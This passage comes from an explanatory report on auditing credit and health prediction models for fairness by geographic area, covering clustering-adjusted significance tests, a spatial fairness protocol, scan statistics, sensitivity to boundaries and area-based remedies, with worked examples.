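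subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here π is the share of the group who have or will get the illness, and λ is the share of the illness's harm that treatment prevents. A group with no illness scores 1, and a group in which everyone is ill and untreated scores 0.

In the next invented example, t is 20%, treatment prevents a fifth of the harm, and each group has 10,000 people.

| | Deprived areas | Other areas |
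|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1,000 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 500 (50%) | 120 (60%) |
| Healthy and flagged | 800 (8.9%) | 240 (2.4%) |
| Score per 10,000 without the model | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Gain from the model | 0.2 × (500 − 800 / 4) = 60 | 0.2 × (120 − 240 / 4) = 12 |
| Score per 10,000 with the model | 9,060 | 9,812 |

The model makes more errors of both kinds in deprived areas, but people there gain five times as much from it as people elsewhere, because more of them are ill. Withdrawing the model because of its unequal error rates would hurt them most. The errors are still a reason to improve the model, since finding 60% of the ill people in deprived areas with the same number of false alarms would raise the gain there from 60 to 80.

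Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a lung-cancer model for 480,488 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study. Doctors would offer a scan to anyone with at least a 1.5% chance of developing the disease within six years. Without screening, the score per 10,000 people was 9,975 in the least deprived Townsend fifth and 9,933 in the most deprived. Screening with the model raised the most deprived fifth's score by 5.0 points (95% interval 4.2 to 5.8) and narrowed the gap from 42 points to 38. Scanning a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap slightly, but only by making every group worse off, so an auditor who looked at the gap alone would have approved both policies.

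When scans are limited, giving one person a scan may mean another goes without. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allowed scans for only 3% of people and found that a lower threshold for the most deprived fifth could raise that group's score by up to 4.2 points, while reducing the whole population's score by no more than 0.8 points. Because this reduction is so small, many health services might choose to favour the deprived group.

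These results depend on the assumption that screening prevents a fifth of lung-cancer deaths in every group. If people in deprived areas are less likely to turn up for a scan, they will gain less than calculated. The formula allows a separate λ for each group, so an auditor with attendance figures can correct for this.

### When the index is also an input

The British heart model, the Scottish score and the cancer-delay model all use a deprivation index as an input. Foryciarz and colleagues see a case for this where social conditions affect the disease, partly because the model may then work better in places with a different mix of patients. They also warn that an index can reinforce existing injustice. For example, if people in poor areas have received too little care, a model that predicts future use of care may learn from the index to predict less use for them.

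Adding area data has usually made little difference to accuracy. The lung-cancer model performed about equally well with and without the Townsend score. The cancer-delay model had an AUC of 0.713 with neighbourhood variables and 0.714 without them. When Frosch and colleagues fitted separate models for the most disadvantaged fifth, the figures were 0.637 and 0.649. Personal data can matter more. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that including ethnicity in a diabetes model raised the gain for Asian patients from about 23 points per 10,000 to 55, because the model had underestimated their risk without it.

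Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, linking 42,665 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital to hundreds of social measures for their home counties. Adding these measures did not improve the models' ability to rank patients by risk of death or readmission. This is unsurprising, since Massachusetts has only 14 counties and each contains many kinds of neighbourhood. A second dataset, which covered nearly every state but also used large areas, gave the same result.

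Some other measures did change. For deaths in hospital, adding one set of county data cut the false-positive rate from 9% to 4% and brought the predicted risks closer to the actual death rates, but the model also flagged fewer of the patients who died. Because the model ranked patients as well as before but flagged fewer of them at the same cutoff, the new data had mainly lowered its scores. Adjusting the old model's scores might have done the same without any social data.

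Yang and colleagues also looked for improvements among five groups of diabetic patients, including Black, elderly and non-English-speaking patients. Of 405 comparisons, 19 showed a significant improvement and 14 a significant decline, with seven of each for Black patients. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results at the 5% level, so 33 is weak evidence of any real effect.

When a model uses the index as an input, a gap in average predictions between index groups may also be partly deliberate. To isolate this part, Thoma and colleagues compared the Scottish scores of the most and least deprived groups after giving both the same pattern of hospital visits and prescriptions. The gap shrank but did not disappear. The most deprived group was younger on average, which should have lowered its scores, so they concluded that the index itself was raising them. A higher score in Scotland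 can lead to extra help from a doctor, but the same effect in a credit model could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan.

Checking calibration by the same index is even less informative, because the model has used the index to get each band's average right. Suppose half the patients in a deprived area are poor and have a 30% risk of illness, while the other half have a 10% risk. A model that uses only the area predicts 20% for everyone. It passes an audit by deprivation band but underestimates the risk of every poor patient by 10 percentage points. An auditor could find this error by grouping the patients by HOUSES, insurance or another household measure that the model has not used.

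## Testing, reporting and acting on a gap between areas

The Commonwealth Bank study used 7,414 loan applications from at most 89 regions. An ordinary significance test of the gap between disadvantaged regions and the rest would treat each application as independent evidence. But people in one region share employers, rents and bank branches, so a single mine closure can change dozens of outcomes at once. The test would therefore make the gap look more certain than it is.

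### How clustering shrinks a sample

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which Leslie Kish proposed for surveys in 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. If each region has B people, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

Here ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between regions rather than within them. If the regions differ in size, their average size is a reasonable substitute for B, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

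Suppose a lender has 8,000 applicants, 200 from each of 40 regions, and refuses 23% of applicants from the ten most disadvantaged regions and 20% of the others. Even a ρ of 0.02 means that the regions' underlying refusal rates have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 0.02 × 199, or 4.98. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives an effective sample of about 1,600 applicants, and multiplying the usual standard error by the square root of the design effect, about 2.2, adjusts it for clustering.

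| | Ignoring clustering | Allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of applicants | 8,000 | 1,606 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 95% interval for the 3-point gap | 0.9 to 5.1 | −1.7 to 7.7 |
| Chance of a gap this large if there were no real difference | 0.5% | 21% |

Collecting more applications from the same regions hardly helps, so the auditor needs to add regions. With 80,000 applicants from these 40 regions, the effective number would rise only to 1,952, and it could never exceed 40 / 0.02, or 2,000.

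The auditor can do a rough check without a formula by calculating one refusal rate for each region and comparing the ten disadvantaged regions' rates with the other thirty. In this example, that gives a standard error of about 2.3 points, close to the figure in the table.

Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many patients they need when a trial assigns whole clinics to a treatment. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) warns that the formula may not suit skewed data or ordered categories. This matters for an audit of average predictions because predicted chances of default are usually skewed, with most near zero.

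The formula also assumes that the regions are independent. Neighbouring regions often resemble each other, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation, so 40 regions may provide less information than 40 unrelated ones. *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra, 2022) proposes a test for how strongly this pattern distorts a measure of bias, and a way to correct for it.

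This is less of a problem for an audit that groups people by SA1. Most large regions contain both low-scoring and high-scoring SA1s, so a mine closure affects both groups and its effects on the gap partly cancel out. Treating every SA1 as independent would still understate the uncertainty, because low-scoring SA1s tend to be near one another.

### A six-step protocol

A correct margin of error shows how far chance could explain a gap, but not whether the regional differences behind it are fair. If a lender refuses more people where jobs are scarce, an auditor has to decide whether that counts against the model. Gandhi Jafta and colleagues at the University of Pretoria set out a protocol for making such decisions openly in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*. It concerns a protected group that is concentrated in some places, and it has six steps:

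1. **Declare who is comparable.** The regulator, with experts and the people affected, lists the features that may legitimately influence the decision and justifies each one. The protocol then removes the part of each feature that location explains. A regulator who disagrees with that adjustment has to say so now. Location is a fair basis for the price of flood insurance, for example, but not for marking down a person's credit score because the neighbourhood is poor.

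2. **Declare how much regional variation a fair system may show.** If the answer is none, every local job shortage looks like discrimination. If any pattern is allowed, the audit can find nothing, because the protected group's own geography is a pattern too. The regulator chooses a point in between by setting the spacing of a grid. With three grid points along each side of a city, the points are half the city's width apart, so only broad differences between districts count as legitimate.

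3. **Fit the spatial models without the outcomes.** The auditor maps the protected group's share of residents and estimates how each feature varies with location. Keeping the lender's decisions out of this step prevents them from influencing the yardstick that will judge them.

4. **Estimate the disparity.** The auditor pairs people with similar adjusted features and looks for pairs in which the person from the area with more of the protected group got the worse result. Repeating the calculation with 1,000 plausible versions of the maps gives a range of values. The test uses a value near the bottom of that range, one that about 95% of the versions exceed.

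5. **Calibrate on the audited population.** The auditor fits the declared fair system to this city's data, simulates 499 sets of decisions from it and recalculates the disparity each time. The model fails if the real disparity is among the highest 5%.

6. **Report.** The report gives the verdict, the declarations, the disparity and its uncertainty, and what a fair system would have scored in the same city.

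The disparity in the fourth step comes from a measure called *B-Fair*:

T = Σ (w × |π₁ − π₂| × Δ) / Σ w

For each pair, w is larger the more alike the two people are, and π₁ and π₂ are the protected group's shares of residents in their areas. Δ is 1 if only the person from the area with the larger share got the bad result, and 0 otherwise. For example, with three equally weighted pairs, suppose the lender refuses an applicant from an area where the share is 60% and approves one from an area where it is 20%. This first pair contributes 0.4. In the second pair the lender approves both applicants, and in the third it refuses only the one from the area with the smaller share. These two pairs contribute nothing, so T is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13.

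Even a fair lender scores above zero on this measure, because some differences in refusals arise by chance. If two equally qualified applicants each have a 20% chance of refusal, there is a 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% chance that the lender refuses only the one from the area with more of the protected group. How much these chance differences raise the score depends on who lives where, so the protocol recalculates the benchmark for every city.

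The protocol's third step requires data on which individuals belong to the protected group, which limits its use with a disadvantage index. An Australian auditor without that data could substitute the share of households in each SA1 that fall in the most disadvantaged quarter of the ABS's household index. Jafta and colleagues say the protocol works with other measures of disparity, but they have not tested this one.

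The adjustment for location is also contentious, because it would treat an applicant who earns $10,000 above the average for a poor suburb as comparable to one who earns $10,000 above the average for a rich suburb. A lender could reasonably object that the second applicant has far more money to repay the loan.

### How often the protocol is right

Jafta and colleagues tested the protocol on simulated cities of 800 people, because nobody knows for certain whether a real lender is fair. In the fair cities, bad outcomes clustered in some districts for reasons unrelated to the protected group. In the unfair cities, people in areas with more of the protected group were also more likely to get a bad outcome than similar people elsewhere. The table shows the share of cities that each method flagged as unfair. A sound test should flag about 5% of the fair cities.

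| Method | Fair cities, true maps known | Unfair cities, true maps known | Fair cities, maps estimated | Unfair cities, maps estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow no regional variation | 15.9% | 64.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Borrow a threshold from cities without clustering | 21.0% | 68.4% | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Calibrate on the audited city | 6.2% | 43.8% | 3.4% | 22.4% |

Ignoring legitimate clustering tripled the expected number of false accusations, and using a borrowed threshold quadrupled it. Local calibration brought the rate of false accusations back to between 3.4% and 6.2%. But when the maps had to be estimated, as they would in a real audit, the protocol caught only 22.4% of the unfair cities.

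Passing the test is weak evidence that a lender is fair. If half of all lenders were as unfair as these simulated ones, a lender that passed would still have a 45% chance of being unfair, compared with 87% for one that failed. An auditor who reports "no significant gap" should say how large a gap the audit could have detected.

The second step, declaring how much variation is fair, affects the results as much as any calculation does. These figures are for cities whose true maps were known.

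| Grid points along each side of the city | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair cities flagged | 10.4% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Unfair cities flagged | 55.0% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 14.6% | 11.0% |

A lender that persuaded its regulator to accept five grid points instead of three would be about two-thirds less likely to be caught. Nobody can tell from the data which number is right, because a cluster of refusals caused by a job shortage can look the same as one caused by discrimination. The regulator should therefore choose the grid before anyone sees the outcomes, and the report should also give the results for the next coarser and next finer grids.

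This choice still matters with larger samples. When the test assumed no regional variation, it flagged 11.0% of fair cities with 400 people and 21.4% of those with 1,600, because more data made it easier to detect that the assumption was false. Even with three grid points, the rate rose from 5.0% to 10.2%. With the borrowed threshold, the rate fell from 25.0% to 17.8%, which is still far above 5%.

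Two of the simulated cities, which the paper picked to make the point, show how a single national threshold can go wrong.

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Verdict with the borrowed threshold | Unfair | Fair |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with the city's own threshold | Fair | Unfair |

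In every simulation, the unfairness came from where people lived. The measure does not capture differences between people whose areas have the same share of the protected group, so it could miss a lender that treats poor applicants worse than their better-off next-door neighbours. Many auditors worry most about this kind of lender.

### Testing whether outcomes depend on location at all

A simpler approach makes no allowance for legitimate regional differences. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm fair if its outcomes are independent of location, so that the approval rate inside any region matches the rate outside it.

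The method scans many candidate regions and calculates how much better separate approval rates inside and outside each region fit the data than a single rate for everyone. It then selects the region with the largest improvement. To test whether chance could produce an improvement that large, the auditor repeatedly simulates the data, keeping all applicants where they are and approving each at random with the overall probability, and scans each simulated dataset in the same way. If the real result ranks third among 1,000 results, 999 of them simulated, the p-value is 3/1,000. Because each simulated result also comes from the strongest region in its dataset, the test accounts for the number of regions scanned.

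Sacharidis and colleagues applied this to 206,418 mortgage applications to Bank of America in 2021, 62% of which were approved. They divided the United States into a grid of 100 by 50 cells and found 59 cells with significantly different approval rates. The strongest result was in northern California, where the bank approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications. The test detects differences in either direction, so a region flagged as "unfair" may be one where applicants were approved unusually often.

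The method is good at filtering out flukes. For example, it correctly did not flag a cell in Iowa where all five applications were refused. With a national refusal rate of 38%, this would happen by chance in about one in 126 cells with five applications.

Its weakness is the definition of fairness. The mortgage test did not account for applicants' incomes or debts, which differ across the country, so an even-handed bank would probably fail it. Jafta and colleagues object that such a test measures the strength of harmless clustering instead of unfairness. Sacharidis and colleagues, however, present the flagged regions as places for an auditor to investigate, not as proof of wrongdoing.

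The scan can also limit the comparison to people with the same true outcome, which removes some legitimate differences. In a test on Los Angeles crime records, a model recognised 58% of serious crimes across the city but only 51% in one part of Hollywood. Different crime rates alone cannot explain that gap, because every case in the comparison was a serious crime.

An auditor with a disadvantage index could first use the scan to find areas with unusual outcomes, then look up their index scores. If those scores vary widely, disadvantage is probably not the main reason for the differences. The protocol is better suited to the final judgement because it compares similar people and specifies which differences count as justified.

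### When a new map changes the verdict

Scanning many regions also guards against the problem shown earlier with four areas in a square, where moving a boundary can create or remove a gap. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives a similar example with 52 people, in which 54% get a negative decision overall but 90% do in one small pocket. An auditor doesn't know in advance where such pockets are, so a boundary may split one and dilute its high rate on both sides.

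*Fairness by "Where"* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same predictions can look fair on one grid and unfair on another. It proposes scoring a model on many grids and reporting the distribution of results, so that a misleading grid shows up as an outlier.

They also tested whether a remedy designed for one set of boundaries works for others. They used a model that identifies crops in satellite images of California's Central Valley and measured how unevenly its accuracy was distributed on 24 grids. Training the model to be fair on a single grid of four strips reduced the total unevenness across all 24 by less than 2%. Training it on a changing selection of grids reduced the total by 21%, with no loss of overall accuracy. With a second version of the accuracy score, the single-grid models reduced unevenness by 24% and 31%, compared with 39% for the model trained on many grids.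 A remedy designed for one map may therefore work on others, but an auditor cannot assume that it will.

A lender that knows an auditor will compare SA4s could tune its model to pass that comparison without closing the gaps between smaller areas. *B-Fair* describes 2022 research in which a model could be steered towards a wide range of fairness results on different maps without becoming less accurate. The auditor should therefore record the boundaries in advance but not disclose them until the model is final.

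Results can also shift without manipulation. In *Learning with Location-based Fairness*, He, Xie and colleagues trained the same crop model twice, changing only its random starting values. The overall scores were almost identical, at 0.573 and 0.572, but the model's accuracy in particular districts changed. A lender that retrains its model should therefore repeat the audit by area, even if the model's overall accuracy is the same.

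Averaging over many grids is less reliable when the data describe people, who are spread less evenly over the land than crop images. Some cells contain only a handful of applicants and have extreme rates by chance. When Sacharidis and colleagues applied Xie's measure to two artificial datasets, the one they had made fair scored worse (0.0522) than the one in which the left half of the map had twice as many approvals as the right (0.0431). An audit of people should therefore use a method that accounts for the number of people in each cell.

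### Changing a model by area

If an auditor finds a convincing gap, the lender could relax its rules for applicants from disadvantaged areas, but this may do little for poor people. The lender in the earlier example refuses 25% of disadvantaged applicants and 15% of others, wherever they live. Its refusal rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in the two lowest IRSD deciles than in other areas. With 10,000 applicants, it could close that gap by approving about 41 more people from those deciles.

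If the lender picked the 41 at random from the people it had refused there, about half of the 41 would be disadvantaged. The gap between areas would disappear, but the gap between disadvantaged people and everyone else would fall only from 10 points to 9.2. Almost two-thirds of the disadvantaged applicants live in other areas and would gain nothing.

A lender that wants to help poor applicants should therefore change how its model treats low incomes, wherever the applicants live. If the lender has no personal data, adjusting by area is better than nothing, but it should expect a small effect.

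Even so, helping better-off residents of poor areas can still be useful. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Fairness*, cite research showing that Black American families with incomes of at least $100,000 tend to live in neighbourhoods with the same disadvantages as those of the average white family earning $30,000 or less. A model that penalises the neighbourhood harms these families too, and a remedy based on income would miss them.

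The law is a more serious obstacle. Where neighbourhoods are racially segregated, a rule that favours some areas also favours some racial groups. Under American law, a lender that chose areas because of their residents' race would risk a claim of disparate treatment (direct or intentional discrimination), even if it meant to help. A lender that chose areas by poverty could still face a claim of disparate impact, described earlier, if its rule left out a protected group more than others.

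Removing location from a model's inputs does not remove these risks, and neither does removing race. Saxena and colleagues also point out that location can carry information relevant to a decision, so deleting it may make a model worse. A lender can reduce the legal risk by choosing areas because of a documented harm rather than their racial make-up, and by measuring the effect on each racial group where the law allows. *B-Fair*, published in 2025, describes a framework for separating outcomes that only depend on where people live from those that affect legally protected groups. A lender would still need legal advice for its own country and product.

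Saxena and colleagues go further and want the law to protect some people from discrimination based on ZIP code. They argue that for poor families an address is close to an unchangeable trait, because landlords often reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers, even in areas the vouchers would cover. An Illinois state senator proposed banning the use of ZIP codes in car-insurance pricing, but the bill failed, and another legislator introduced a similar one in 2023. The argument is stronger for people who cannot move than for those who chose their suburb and could leave, but a ban would cover both groups.

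Area-based remedies work best when the harm depends on where people live. Saxena and colleagues describe a Bloomberg investigation which found that Amazon's same-day delivery disproportionately excluded minority neighbourhoods, and that income alone did not explain the pattern. Everyone in an excluded neighbourhood goes without the service, rich or poor, so extending the delivery zone helps exactly the people who were harmed. They also cite a ProPublica investigation which found that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance than equally risky drivers in mostly white ones. Removing the surcharge in the minority neighbourhoods would likewise help the drivers who had been paying it.

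Risk can differ between places, as it does with floods, so an insurer has good reason to check the claims data before changing a price. But those differences do not justify charging different prices to drivers whose risk is the same.

The lender should test any remedy on people as well as on places, as with the lending study's choice among models. *B-Fair* notes a criticism that research in this field rarely checks whether correcting by location helps the intended protected group.

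### What to report

A reader should be able to check the result of an audit by area and compare it with others. The report should include:

1. The group the auditor was worried about, and whether the finding concerns places, poor people or a protected group.
2. The index, its edition and the size of the areas, with any overlap between the index's variables and the outcome the model predicts.
3. The date of the addresses, the share of people placed at each geographic level, and the number and outcomes of those without an area.
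4. The cutoff, the share of people below it, and the results for a stricter and a looser one.
5. The features that make two people comparable, and the amount of regional variation that counts as fair, with proof that both choices came before the results.
6. The number of people and the number of separate areas in each group.
7. The gap in average predictions, decisions and, if possible, error rates, with intervals that allow for clustering.
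8. The benchmark for a fair system in this population, if the audit uses a threshold, and the smallest gap it could reliably detect.
9. The results with a second index and with different boundaries.
10. An estimate of how many people the area groups misclassify, if the report draws any conclusion about individuals.
11. For any remedy, the gaps before and after it, both by area and by personal income or protected group, and the number of people who gained from it.

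The lender with applicants from 40 regions shows how the wording can go wrong. An auditor who ignored clustering might write:

> The model discriminates against poor people, refusing them 3 percentage points more often than others (p = 0.005).

The audit compared regions, not poor people with others, and it did not establish why the refusal rates differed. The p-value is also wrong, because it treats 8,000 applicants from 40 regions as independent. A sentence that the evidence supports would be:

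> The lender refused 23% of applicants from the ten most disadvantaged regions and 20% of those from the other 30. This gap of 3 points (95% interval −1.7 to 7.7, allowing for clustering) is too uncertain to show a consistent difference between the two kinds of region. It also does not measure how the lender treats poor applicants.
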